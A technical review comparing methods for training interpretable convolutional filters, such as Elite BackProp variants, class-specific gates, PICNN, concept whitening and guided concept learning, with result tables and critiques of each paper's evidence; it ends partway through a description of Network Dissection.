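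The slope of the loss with respect to the norm is $q_{ik} - t$. In the example it is −0.73 for a target of 1, so training raises the response, and +0.27 for a target of 0, so training lowers it. Elite BackProp's penalty can only lower responses.

Pushing up the responses of the chosen filters also makes it harder for the network to reduce the loss just by rescaling its activations. Halving all activations in the layer would move those responses towards or below their thresholds, which would raise the loss.

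The loss does not reward a filter for responding to one concept. If the table assigns a filter only to bathrooms, the ideal filter is on for every picture of a bathroom and off for every other picture. A filter that responds to toilets, sinks and bathtubs comes closer to this than one that responds only to toilets, because some pictures of bathrooms show no toilet.

### The five training strategies

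Padalkar and colleagues tried the loss in five ways:

- TS1: Train without the new loss for 50 epochs, choose the top K filters per class, then train with it for another 50.
- TS2: Choose the top K from the pretrained network's responses and use the new loss for all 100 epochs.
- TS3: Choose K filters per class at random and use the new loss for all 100 epochs.
- TS4: As TS3, but without the classification loss.
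- TS5: As TS3, but without subtracting the thresholds.

All five started from a VGG16 with ImageNet weights. K was 5 for tasks with two or three classes and 20 for the two largest tasks. Four of the tasks are about rooms. The first has bathrooms and bedrooms, the second adds kitchens, the third adds dining and living rooms, and the fourth adds five more rooms, such as offices and hotel rooms. Roads A consists of desert roads, forest roads and streets, and roads B consists of desert roads, driveways and highways. The last task is telling apart 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

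The baseline is Padalkar and colleagues' earlier system NeSyFOLD, which extracts rules from a network trained with the top-K version of Elite BackProp. The first table gives the rules' accuracy in per cent, with the size of the rule set in brackets. Size is the total number of conditions in all the rules. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Strategy | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 5 rooms | 10 rooms | Roads A | Roads B | 43 signs | Mean |
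|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 92 (12) | 86 (16) | 67 (30) | 44 (65) | 91 (7) | 78 (23) | 85 (99) | 78 (36) |
| TS1, late top-K | 94 (10) | 87 (17) | 61 (19) | 44 (50) | 93 (13) | 82 (24) | 80 (76) | 77 (30) |
| TS2, early top-K | 96 (5) | 92 (11) | 78 (22) | 63 (35) | 94 (7) | 85 (18) | 91 (67) | 86 (24) |
| TS3, random | 98 (5) | 95 (7) | 75 (8) | 61 (29) | 97 (7) | 89 (18) | 95 (43) | 87 (17) |
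| TS4, no classification loss | 94 (5) | 86 (5) | 62 (7) | 48 (16) | 93 (7) | 82 (11) | 90 (44) | 79 (14) |
| TS5, no thresholds | 94 (8) | 88 (16) | 56 (25) | 8 (1) | 89 (11) | 74 (17) | 17 (6) | 61 (12) |

The second table gives the fidelity of the rules in per cent, with the network's own accuracy in brackets.

| Strategy | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 5 rooms | 10 rooms | Roads A | Roads B | 43 signs | Mean |
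|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 93 (97) | 87 (94) | 70 (85) | 49 (70) | 92 (96) | 82 (89) | 85 (98) | 80 (90) |
| TS1, late top-K | 95 (97) | 89 (94) | 63 (85) | 48 (70) | 94 (96) | 85 (88) | 80 (98) | 79 (90) |
| TS2, early top-K | 97 (97) | 94 (94) | 78 (84) | 66 (69) | 96 (96) | 91 (88) | 90 (97) | 87 (89) |
| TS3, random | 98 (97) | 95 (94) | 75 (85) | 63 (69) | 97 (96) | 89 (88) | 95 (98) | 87 (90) |
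| TS4, no classification loss | 49 (50) | 30 (33) | 15 (20) | 7 (10) | 32 (33) | 32 (33) | 3 (3) | 24 (26) |
| TS5, no thresholds | 94 (96) | 89 (92) | 58 (80) | 0 (21) | 90 (96) | 75 (87) | 17 (94) | 60 (81) |

The paper's headline figures are for TS3. Its rules were nine percentage points more accurate than the baseline's (87% instead of 78%), its rule sets were 53% smaller (17 conditions instead of 36), and its accuracy was within 3% of the network's. The 3% is an average. With two or three classes, the rules were slightly more accurate than the network, but they were ten points less accurate with five rooms and eight points less accurate with ten.

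### Top-K filters against random ones

TS2 and TS3 are the only pair that differ solely in the choice of filters. Random filters did better by 1.6 percentage points on average. They were ahead by two to four points on five tasks, and behind by three points on the five-room task and two points on the ten-room task. Average fidelity was the same. Random filters led to smaller rule sets on four tasks and rule sets of the same size on the other three.

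Padalkar and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between runs. In the NeSyFOLD experiments, accuracy on the room and road tasks typically varied by one to three points, so it isn't clear that random filters are more accurate. Their advantage in rule-set size looks more reliable, especially for five rooms (8 conditions instead of 22). Still, it's surprising that choosing filters by their activations, the central idea of top-K, brought no clear benefit.

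Padalkar and colleagues suggest that filters that respond strongly after ordinary training may not be the best ones for the new loss. One possible reason is that the strongest filters for different classes overlap, but this is a guess without counts of the overlaps, and some of the results count against it. If the same filters respond most to bathrooms and bedrooms, the two classes get nearly the same targets, and the loss does little to separate them. Top-K should then do worst on the larger room tasks, whose classes look most alike, but those are the two tasks where it did better.

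When there are many classes, a random table assigns many filters to more than one class. If the program draws 20 of the 512 filters independently for each of the 43 signs, about four-fifths of the filters chosen for one sign will also belong to at least one other. These shared filters have a target of 1 for signs that may have nothing in common, so training teaches them to respond to unrelated things. The rules can avoid shared filters, since roughly four of each sign's 20 filters would belong to it alone. With three classes and a K of 5, only about 2% of the chosen filters would be shared.

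### The other comparisons change more than one thing

TS1 chose its filters later than TS2 and had half as much training with the new loss. Its rules were nine points less accurate than TS2's. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the choice of filters, which came from a network that had so far trained only for classification, but the shorter training is an equally plausible cause.

The comparison with Elite BackProp is even harder to interpret. The baseline's figures match those in the NeSyFOLD paper after rounding, so the researchers apparently reused them instead of rerunning the experiments. Padalkar and colleagues had trained those networks at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, with the penalty active only for the final 50 epochs. TS2 and TS3 used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for 100 epochs. With steps ten times larger and twice as many of them, the new loss could move the weights up to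 about twenty times as far, ignoring later reductions in the learning rate. For the ten-room task, the baseline's rules also came from only the 10% of training images in each class that the network classified most confidently, which may have made the rules worse.

TS1's schedule is the most like the baseline's, with ordinary training first and then 50 epochs of the extra loss. Its rules were no more accurate than the baseline's (77% against 78%) and only moderately smaller. This suggests that much of the nine-point gain may come from applying the loss early and for long enough, and less from the loss's ability to push filters up. Settling this would require training Elite BackProp on the same schedule as TS3.

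The traffic-sign figures are also noisy. The baseline's accuracy was 85%, with a spread of 13 points between runs, and the results for TS1 to TS4 all fall within that range.

TS4 and TS5 each remove one part of TS3, so they help to evaluate the loss but not the choice of filters. Without the thresholds, the sigmoid receives a norm, which is never negative, so its output can't fall below 0.5 and no filter can be properly off. This did little harm with two rooms, but with ten rooms the rules were right 8% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

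Without the classification loss, the network's final layer never learns to classify, so its predictions are no better than chance and the fidelity figures are meaningless. But the rules use the filters directly, and they were still 79% accurate. The target table contains the class labels, so training a filter to be on for bathrooms and off for all other rooms is already a form of classification. This makes the rules' accuracy less remarkable than Padalkar and colleagues say it is.

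### More classes

The four room tasks show most clearly what happens as a task grows, because they add classes step by step. The rules became less accurate under every strategy, but much of the decline came from the network itself, whose accuracy fell from 97% to about 70%. The gap in accuracy between the network and the rules is therefore more informative. Between the two-room and ten-room tasks, it grew from 5 points to 26 for Elite BackProp, from 1 to 6 for TS2, and from −1 to 8 for TS3.

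Results depend on more than the number of classes. All the strategies except TS5 did far better on 43 traffic signs than on ten rooms. In the NeSyFOLD paper, Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the clear edges in pictures of signs. The signs are also designed to look different from one another, while an office and a home office share most of their furniture.

### What the filters responded to

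To see what the filters had learned, Padalkar and colleagues took the first rule for each room in the three-room task and picked the first filter in it that had to be on. They then looked at the three images that activated each filter most. The bathroom filters responded to toilets and sinks, the bedroom filters to beds, and the kitchen filters to stoves and cabinets. This was also true for TS4. The researchers conclude that their loss is enough to produce meaningful concepts.

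The filters are clearly relevant to their rooms, but one responds to both toilets and sinks and another to both stoves and cabinets, so each responds to two concepts. Another filter in the same rule set was labelled "wall3_cabinet2" because it responded to a combination of wall and cabinet. One would expect mixed filters like these from a loss that rewards recognising the room. The sample is also tiny, with one filter per room and strategy, and it includes no filters from an ordinary network or from Elite BackProp for comparison.

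The size of the traffic-sign rules supports the same conclusion. Kasioumis and Inakoshi had imagined that Elite BackProp would learn one filter for "prohibited" and another for an arrow to the right. A user could then describe a foreign "no right turn" sign by writing a rule that combines the two, without any new images. Rules of this kind need at least two conditions for most signs. TS3's rules average one condition per sign (43 for 43 signs), which suggests that many of its filters detect a whole sign. Elite BackProp's rules are less accurate, but they average 2.3 conditions per sign, which leaves more room for combining filters.

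Shorter rules are therefore not always more informative. The rule "If the stop-sign filter is on, this is a stop sign" is very short, but it doesn't show what in the image the network responded to.

### Doing without a table

A few months later, Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, dropped the table altogether. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to all the others, so it has no convolutional filters to assign. Padalkar and Gupta replaced its final layer with a layer of artificial neurons whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and trained it with three losses. The first makes the outputs similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. The second pushes each output $z$ towards 0 or 1 by penalising

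$$-\,z\log z - (1-z)\log(1-z),$$

which is the same cross-entropy as before, with the neuron's own output in place of a target from the table. The third penalises all outputs equally, so that few neurons are on at once.

With this approach, neither a person nor a ranking assigns neurons to classes. The rules were on average 5.14% more accurate than an ordinary vision transformer. This shows that accurate rules don't require a table, but not that training without one is better, since the type of network changed as well. Padalkar and Gupta also set a more modest goal, that each neuron represent "a few distinct high-level concepts" instead of exactly one.

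### Which to use

Padalkar and colleagues recommend TS2 or TS3 when the rules should agree closely with the network, and TS4 when the smallest possible rule set matters most. Their results support this advice for someone who wants short, accurate rules. They also support starting the loss early and keeping the thresholds, particularly when there are many classes. Top-K and random filters differ little. Top-K may be safer when many classes look alike, although the evidence is only a difference of two or three points on two tasks.

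The results don't show which strategy is best for making each filter respond to one concept, and they are little help in choosing between the two original versions of Elite BackProp. TS3 resembles a fixed prior because its table is arbitrary and never changes, but its loss can strengthen a chosen filter that hardly responds at first. In Elite BackProp, such a filter depends on the classification loss to strengthen it and might stay inactive. An arbitrary table could therefore work well in TS3 but badly as a fixed prior.

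Nobody seems to have compared the two original versions directly. Kasioumis and colleagues left the fixed prior out of their experiments. Both versions have road results, but the network with the uniform prior started from random weights, while the top-K network started from ImageNet weights.

Until someone runs that comparison, the choice depends mostly on what the user knows. A fixed prior suits a user who has a handful of classes and a good idea of which objects they share, because it lets the user plan the sharing and give some classes more filters than others. Top-K is more practical with dozens of classes or without that knowledge. A user with a pretrained network can also choose the top K once and freeze the table, then check the assignments and correct them by hand before training continues.

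## Using gates, filter groups or concept labels instead

Elite BackProp needs a table of which filters may respond to which class, and its penalty can only push responses down. Other methods for getting interpretable filters let the network learn the table during training, compare filters with one another, or train on examples of the concepts themselves.

### Gates that open for one class

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) puts a gate after every filter of the last convolutional layer. The gates form a matrix $G$ with a row for each class, a column for each filter and values between 0 and 1. In some epochs, the program multiplies each feature map by its gate from the row for the image's class. If four filters have activations of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, and the row for "plane" is 1, 0, 0.2 and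 0, the final layer receives 2.0, 0, 0.12 and 0.

In the other epochs, images take the ordinary path without gates. The finished network also uses this path, since nobody knows the class of a new image. In its simplest form, the whole loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{gated}} + \lambda_2 \max\Big(\sum_{c,j} G_{cj} - g,\; 0\Big).$$

The first two terms are the cross-entropies of the two paths, and the third penalises the sum of all gates when it exceeds a limit $g$. After each gate update, the program divides every column by its largest value, so each filter keeps a gate of 1 for at least one class. Liang and colleagues alternate between the paths because the gated path blocks most filters and so passes back much weaker gradients. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one epoch in three uses the gates.

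The loss has no term for a filter's response to the wrong class, so the pressure to specialise must be indirect. Suppose a filter belongs to "truck". In gated epochs, the final layer receives its response to trucks but never its response to planes, and learns to treat the filter as evidence against "plane". If the filter then responds to a plane in an ordinary epoch, it lowers the score for the correct class, and the gradient pushes the response down. (Liang and colleagues' own explanation is that the two paths have to give similar outputs, but the loss doesn't compare them.)

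To measure class selectivity, they calculate how much information each filter's activation gives about whether an image belongs to a particular class. The mutual information score (MIS) takes the best class for each filter and averages over the filters:

$$\text{MIS} = \operatorname{mean}_j\, \max_c\; I(A_j;\, \text{class is } c).$$

On CIFAR-10, the gates raised the score from 0.112 to 0.160, about half of the roughly 0.33 that perfect class detectors would score. Accuracy hardly changed there (91.7% to 91.9%), and on the six PASCAL VOC animals it rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it fell from 69.8% to 67.8%, although Liang and colleagues write that the gates don't sacrifice accuracy.

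The ImageNet scores of 0.551 without gates and 0.626 with them don't fit the published definition. Under that definition, with 1,000 equally common classes, knowing for certain whether an image belongs to a particular class would score only about 0.008.

Liang and colleagues present shared filters as an advantage over older methods that assign filters to classes in advance. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, however, they set the limit $g$ equal to the number of filters. Each filter's column of gates already contains a 1, so this limit leaves nothing for a second class. With ten classes, the average gate of 0.1000 confirms that each of the 64 filters had practically one class. The limit was looser on PASCAL VOC, where the average filter's gates added up to 1.2.

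In a separate experiment, the researchers fixed the gates by hand, assigning six filters to each CIFAR-10 class and leaving four open to all classes. A user of Elite BackProp's fixed prior might write a similar overlapping table. The weights of filters for different classes became about half as correlated as in an ordinary network.

The filters also became necessary for recognising their classes. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters with a gate above 0.5 for "plane", the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise planes after losing the 10% of filters most active on them.

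To see where single filters responded, they compared each filter's active region with the animal's outline using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For cats, the average IoU rose from 0.38 to 0.47. But a filter that covers the whole cat scores higher than one that covers only the head, so the test favours class detectors over part detectors. A gate assigns a filter to one class, but the method doesn't separate the concepts within that class.

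### Drawing the assignments at random

*PICNN* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the gates with probabilities. For each image, the program randomly turns each filter on or off. If a filter's probability for "cat" is 0.9, it stays on for about nine cat pictures in ten. The program runs the final layers on the complete feature maps and, separately, on the maps of only the filters that are on. It then adds the two classification losses, giving double weight to the loss from the filters that are on.

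A random draw has no useful slope, so ordinary backpropagation can't adjust the probabilities. Guo and colleagues write the draw as $z = p + \eta$, where $\eta$ is whatever number makes the sum 0 or 1, and treat $\eta$ as a constant. The slope of $z$ with respect to $p$ is then 1, so the gradient reaches the probability unchanged.

When they used the true class to look up the probabilities, the second loss quickly fell to almost zero, because the pattern of blocked filters revealed the class and the network didn't need to learn anything about the image. They now use a class drawn from the network's own prediction. Liang and colleagues' gates use the true class, so their network could take the same shortcut, though the ordinary epochs limit how much it can help.

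Guo and colleagues compared several methods, all on a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the MIS in brackets. "Compositional" is Shen and colleagues' method, which groups filters by similarity.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | PASCAL VOC animals | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2 (0.191) | 78.2 (0.203) | 89.5 (0.148) |
| Class-specific gate | 83.0 (0.132) | 78.1 (0.148) | 88.8 (0.115) |
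| Compositional | 95.5 (0.067) | 75.4 (0.140) | 87.1 (0.052) |
| PICNN | 95.1 (0.243) | 80.0 (0.246) | 89.6 (0.224) |

PICNN's filters are clearly the most class-selective, with no real loss of accuracy on these small tasks. The gate's results are hard to believe, because Liang and colleagues reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, and their gates raised the MIS instead of lowering it. Guo and colleagues may have run the gate with unsuitable settings, so this comparison is weak evidence against it. The compositional network's low scores are also weak evidence about its interpretability, because a filter for a part that several animals share should score low on class selectivity.

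Guo and colleagues also tested how completely PICNN separates the classes. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 94.8% of images correctly with only the filters for one class, and 33.3% with only the other filters. If the network's own prediction selects the filters in this test, as it does in training, the first figure is less impressive, because the filters were chosen using the network's answer. On the PASCAL VOC animals, the network was still right 63.9% of the time without the class's own filters. With another architecture, EfficientNet-B0, it was right 87.3% of the time, so the remaining filters carried most of the information.

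PICNN loses more accuracy as the number of classes grows. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% with 100 classes and from 61.9% to 55.5% with 200. PICNN therefore suits tasks with perhaps ten classes, where a user wants filters that work as class detectors. It needs no annotation beyond class labels, and training takes at most 5% longer.

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows why it matters whether a filter has exactly one class. It describes a filter with a selectivity of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. When a system amplified all "cat" filters, including this one, in a picture of a dog, "dog" sometimes became more probable. Choosing only filters whose strongest class was "cat" solved much of the problem, and this rule raised the overall success rate of such manipulations from 58.9% to 76.3%.

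*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) also focuses on classes, but doesn't try to give each filter a separate meaning. The average of its network's last feature maps equals the heat map from Grad-CAM, a common method for showing which regions of an image support a class. Users can therefore see these regions without running Grad-CAM, but they can't see what any single filter responds to.

### Groups of filters that respond in the same place

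*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) presents Concept Group Learning, which divides the filters of every layer into equal-sized groups before training and encourages the filters in each group to respond to the same regions of an image. Its extra losses don't use class labels.

To compare two filters, the program first turns each feature map, before ReLU, into a map $\psi$ of values between 0 and 1 that represent how likely the filter is to be active in each cell. The distance between two such maps is

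$$D(\psi_1,\psi_2) = \frac{2\,\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1}{\lVert\psi_1\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_2\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_1-\psi_2\rVert_1},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. For maps of zeros and ones, this is exactly 1 minus the IoU. Take the maps 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1, 0. They share one cell and together cover three, so their IoU is 1/3. The formula gives $2 \cdot 2/(2+2+2) = 2/3$. The first extra loss averages this distance over random pairs of filters from the same group.

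The second extra loss is the average distance of a filter's activity from its centre, which keeps the response in one area. This suits concepts like wheels better than concepts like grass or sky.

The third term replaces ordinary weight decay. For each group, it adds the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Unlike ordinary weight decay, it pushes a group's weights toward zero just as strongly when they are already small. The weights of unneeded groups can therefore reach zero, which should stop several groups from all learning "car".

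No loss term pushes different groups towards different regions. The losses also compare filters only within an image, so a whole group could respond to heads in one image and wheels in the next without penalty. The template method of Zhang and colleagues has the same gap.

Varshneya and colleagues first tested Concept Group Learning on artificial pictures of two coloured shapes, where the network only had to detect whether a picture contained a square. The pictures involve 15 concepts: three shapes, three colours and nine combinations. The second layer had filters for 14 of these concepts with Concept Group Learning, and for 10 with ordinary weight decay. The method recovered colours and shapes that were not included in the task's labels.

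On real photographs, they counted the unique detectors in each layer, which are the different labels that Network Dissection assigns to the layer's filters. Network Dissection tests filters against annotated images. The table gives the total across the layers they examined.

| Network and dataset | Detectors, ordinary | Detectors, third term only | Detectors, all terms | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, all terms |
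|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | 130 | 173 | 185 | 51.14 | 50.46 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 136 | 137 | 141 | 56.30 | 55.09 |
| VGG16, Places365 | 315 | not given | 332 | 54.91 | 54.91 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 259 | not given | 266 | 71.79 | 70.55 |

The only large gain is for AlexNet on Places365, where 43 of the 55 additional detectors came from the replacement for weight decay alone. The grouping itself therefore seems to contribute little. Both ImageNet networks lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, although Varshneya and colleagues write that the loss was less than one point in each case.

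The number of unique detectors is also an odd measure for this method, because a group whose filters all learned the same concept, as intended, would add only one. A higher count also doesn't mean that each filter responds to only one concept.

At best, the method yields one concept per group, and people still have to name the groups. Its advantage over an activation penalty is that it doesn't depend on classes, so it could also be used for tasks without them.

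### Groups that form during training

The compositional networks of Shen and colleagues also work with groups, but the program forms them itself. It measures the similarity of two filters as the correlation between their feature maps, over all positions and training images, plus 1. The result lies between 0 and 2. For each group $k$, the program adds up the similarities of its filters to one another, which gives $w_k$, and to all filters in the layer, which gives $t_k$. With $K$ groups, the loss is

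$$L_{\text{group}} = -\left(\frac{w_1}{t_1} + \frac{w_2}{t_2} + \dots + \frac{w_K}{t_K}\right).$$

Suppose two groups each have two filters, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and 0 between them. For each group, the numerator is 2 + 2 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 7.6, which includes each filter's similarity to itself. The denominator adds the four similarities of 1 between the groups, giving 11.6, so the ratio is 0.66. If the correlation between the groups fell to −0.5, the ratio would rise to 0.79. Training therefore makes filters within a group more similar and also makes the groups less similar to each other, which Concept Group Learning does not do directly.

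After each pass through the training data, the program regroups the filters with spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing items by their pairwise similarities. There were 5 groups for single animals and 16 for six animals. No one labels parts in the images, and the filters can respond to a wing-shaped area or across the sky.

Unlike an activation penalty, this approach can separate a cat's head from its legs even if every image with an object shows a cat. The two parts appear in different places, so their filters fall into different groups.

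To check the filters, Shen and colleagues measured what share $P_j$ of a filter's active region fell on each marked part, such as the head, the torso, the legs or the background. The inconsistency of the filter is then

$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j.$$

A filter that always stays on the head scores 0, and one that is half on the head and half on the torso scores 0.69. The compositional networks were more consistent than ordinary and template networks when their filters covered the same share of the image. Ordinary networks scored barely better than feature maps shuffled at random between images, which fits the earlier finding that annotators couldn't identify anything in most AlexNet filters.

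When testing the networks that tell six animals apart, however, Shen and colleagues treated each whole animal as one concept, so the test can't distinguish a filter for a cat's head from one for the whole cat. These networks are also trained with an additional loss that encourages each filter group to respond to few classes. The evidence that filters represent parts therefore comes mainly from the single-class networks.

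VGG-16's accuracy on single animals fell from 98.7% to 97.1%, compared with 95.4% for the template network. On six animals it fell from 89.7% to 87.5%, while the template network reached 91.6%. The figures for the ordinary and template networks are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had published, and Shen and colleagues added batch normalisation to their own VGG-16, so the comparison isn't exact. Shen and colleagues didn't try more than six classes, because each class would then have very few filters.

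### An axis for each labelled concept

With all these methods, someone has to find out afterwards what a filter or group responds to. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) instead starts with a list of concepts and example images for each. Its module replaces a batch normalisation layer, which rescales each filter's values to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

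Whitening does the same and also removes the correlations between filters. Suppose two filters have a correlation of 0.8. Pictures of airplanes typically lie 2 standard deviations above average on the first and 1 on the second, and pictures of beds the other way round. Seen as arrows, (2, 1) and (1, 2) point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. Whitening multiplies them by

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.49 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 1.49 \end{pmatrix},$$

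which turns them into (2.24, 0) and (0, 2.24). The two concepts now lie at right angles.

In a real layer with hundreds of filters, the concepts won't happen to land on the axes, so the module also rotates the space. Rotation leaves whitened data uncorrelated, which gives the program complete freedom to choose the rotation $Q$. It looks for

$$\max_Q\; \sum_{j} \operatorname{mean}_{x\in X_j} \big(q_j^{\top}\psi(x)\big) \quad \text{with } Q^{\top}Q = I,$$

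where $X_j$ is the set of example images for concept $j$, $\psi(x)$ the whitened response to an image and $q_j$ the $j$-th axis. Every 20 batches, the program adjusts the rotation with the example images. In between, it trains the rest of the network to classify.

The concept examples can come from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues classified scenes in Places365 but took their concepts from MS COCO, where people had drawn boxes around 80 kinds of object. Training four pretrained networks for one more epoch with three concepts changed their accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points.

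In an ordinary network, the average similarity between images of different concepts was 0.94 times the similarity between images of the same concept. With whitening, the ratio fell to 0.35. Adding a loss for classifying the concepts to an ordinary network only lowered it to 0.85, so the concept labels alone would not have been enough to separate the concepts.

After the rotation, the map on each axis is a weighted sum of many filters' maps, so the method doesn't assign one concept to each filter in the usual sense. The filters themselves may still mix concepts as much as before. If the user supplies only a few concepts, most axes have none assigned.

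Naming an axis after a concept doesn't guarantee that it represents that concept either. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background. An early layer can't represent an airplane, so the axis learned the best available substitute. When the module was in the 16th layer, the images that activated the axis most showed airplanes.

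Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing all correlation may be too strict for concepts that belong together, such as "airplane" and "sky". *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) keeps the relationship between parent and child concepts. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2024) estimates where in an image each concept appears and uses only that region to guide the rotation. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies the original idea outside image recognition, to networks that classify materials.

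Concept whitening is a better choice than an activation penalty when the user already knows which concepts matter and has pictures of them. It also works with many classes, as the results on 365 kinds of scene show.

### A filter for each phrase

Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021), in *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*, come closest to naming each filter in advance. They took phrases such as "orange beak" from written descriptions of the images and kept those most typical of each class. For the 200 bird species of CUB200-2011, this left 398 phrases. They then added a layer with one filter per phrase.

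A uniqueness loss trains each filter to be on when its phrase occurs in the image's description and off otherwise. Padalkar and colleagues later used the same cross-entropy to train filters on or off, but their targets depended only on the image's class. With a uniqueness loss, two birds of the same species have different targets if their descriptions differ, so the loss can separate concepts within a class. Some targets are wrong because people don't describe everything. If nobody mentions a bird's red legs, the target for the "red leg" filter is 0 even though the legs are in the picture.

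The uniqueness loss alone can fail to separate concepts that usually appear together. In most training images with a "red leg", the bird also has a "white patch", and the "red leg" filter learned to respond to the white patch. A second loss therefore places feature maps and phrases in a common space, so that the meaning of the words also affects what a filter learns. A filter's map for an image with the concept has to be closer to the filter's phrase than to other phrases. It also has to be closer to that phrase than the filter's map for an image without the concept is.

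For each filter, Wickramanayake and colleagues took the ten images with the strongest responses and checked whether the region that activated the filter matched its phrase. On CUB200-2011, the region matched 78.8% of the time with the uniqueness loss alone, 61.9% with the second loss alone and 84.1% with both. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 80.1%, which isn't surprising because the network had received much more information than class labels. With descriptions of only five images per class, accuracy still reached 78.9%.

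They also tested the template method, which didn't converge on the 200 bird species or on 102 types of flower. On the PASCAL VOC animals it reached 72.4%, compared with 89.6% for a VGG-16 without templates. The 72.4% is far below the 91.6% that Zhang and colleagues report for VGG-16, so the two groups must have trained or tested differently.

Twenty volunteers ranked the networks by how well the regions highlighted by each network's most active filter picked out a body part. The guided network had an average rank of 1.88 out of 4, and the template network 2.74.

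Wickramanayake and colleagues tested whether the concepts carried over to other animals. They took a network trained on the six PASCAL VOC animals and retrained only its final layer on deer, rabbits, polar bears, otters and foxes. The retrained network was 96% accurate, and the "horn" filter contributed to recognising deer, but so did the "feathery tail" filter. The descriptions of the original animals came from Wikipedia articles, so every cow presumably had the same phrases. In that case, two phrases that apply only to cows have identical targets, and only the second loss can separate them.

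If good descriptions exist, this method is better than an activation penalty for anyone who needs named concepts in a rule. Writing descriptions for a new task would take a lot of work, though less than marking every part by hand.

### Which method to use

Researchers can also repair a filter after training. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a filter in an ImageNet network that responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The two concepts produced different patterns of activity in the previous layer, so the researchers could rearrange the weights to make two filters, each of which responds much more strongly to one of the concepts. Their algorithm works only for mixed filters whose concepts differ in this way. It is worth considering when only a few filters in an otherwise satisfactory network are confusing.

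None of the six main papers compares its method with Elite BackProp. An activation penalty is still the simplest option for someone who has only class labels and wants short rules, because it needs no second path, filter groups or concept examples. The changes in accuracy below are in percentage points and come from each method's developers, who used different tasks and networks.

| Method | What it yields | Labels beyond the classes | Change in accuracy | Better than an activation penalty when |
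|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-specific gate | One or a few classes per filter | None | −1.9 to +0.7 | Training should decide how many filters each class gets |
| PICNN | One class per filter | None | −6.4 to +3.7 | There are few classes and the user wants class detectors |
| Concept Group Learning | At best, one concept per group | None; its extra losses need no class labels | −1.2 to 0 | The task has no classes |
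| Compositional network | One part or region per group | None | −2.2 to +0.5 | The parts to separate belong to the same class |
| Concept whitening | One concept per chosen axis | Example images of each concept | −0.6 to +0.2 | The user has a list of concepts and pictures of them |
| Guided concept learning | One named concept per filter | Descriptions of images | +2.4 to +6.8 | Descriptions exist and the filters need names |

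## Checking a filter's label against annotated images and human judgement

Even a filter trained for a particular phrase can learn something else, as the "red leg" filter did. If "bathtub" is the right label for a filter, the filter should respond to the bathtub itself rather than to something near it, and to most bathtubs but little else. Each test below checks only part of this, so it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort and continue only if the label passes.

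### The images that activate the filter most

The usual first step is to look at the regions where the filter is active in the ten or so images that activate it most. If these images have nothing in common, there is no point in checking the label further.

Even if the images that activate a filter most strongly have something in common, a label based on them may be wrong. Suppose a filter responds to 60 pictures of bathtubs with activations between 8 and 10, and to 300 pictures of white sinks with activations between 5 and 7. The top ten images will all show bathtubs. But if a rule-extraction program counts the filter as "on" above 4, five-sixths of the 360 images that turn it on will show sinks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) mention a similar criticism, that pictures generated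 by a program to activate a filter as strongly as possible can miss a pattern that produces, say, 70% of the maximum activation.

The way researchers draw the active region also affects what people see. For their pictures, Zhang and colleagues used an elaborate method to outline the regions of their own filters. For ordinary filters they drew a round patch around every active cell, because the elaborate method has difficulty when a filter's responses have no consistent outline. Part of the visible difference between the two kinds of filter may therefore come from the drawing. (For the numerical scores, they used the round patches for both.)

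### Measuring overlap with Network Dissection

A stricter test compares the active region with regions that people have marked. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built a collection called Broden for this purpose by merging several annotated datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The test treats each filter as if its job were to mark out one of these concepts:

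1. Run all the images through the network and collect the filter's feature maps.
2. Find the activation threshold that only 0.5% of the filter's values exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the annotations, filling in the values between cells smoothly.
4. Mark every pixel that reaches the threshold. These pixels are the filter's region.
5. For each concept, add up the overlap between the filter's region and the concept's region over all images, and divide it by the total area that the two regions cover together:

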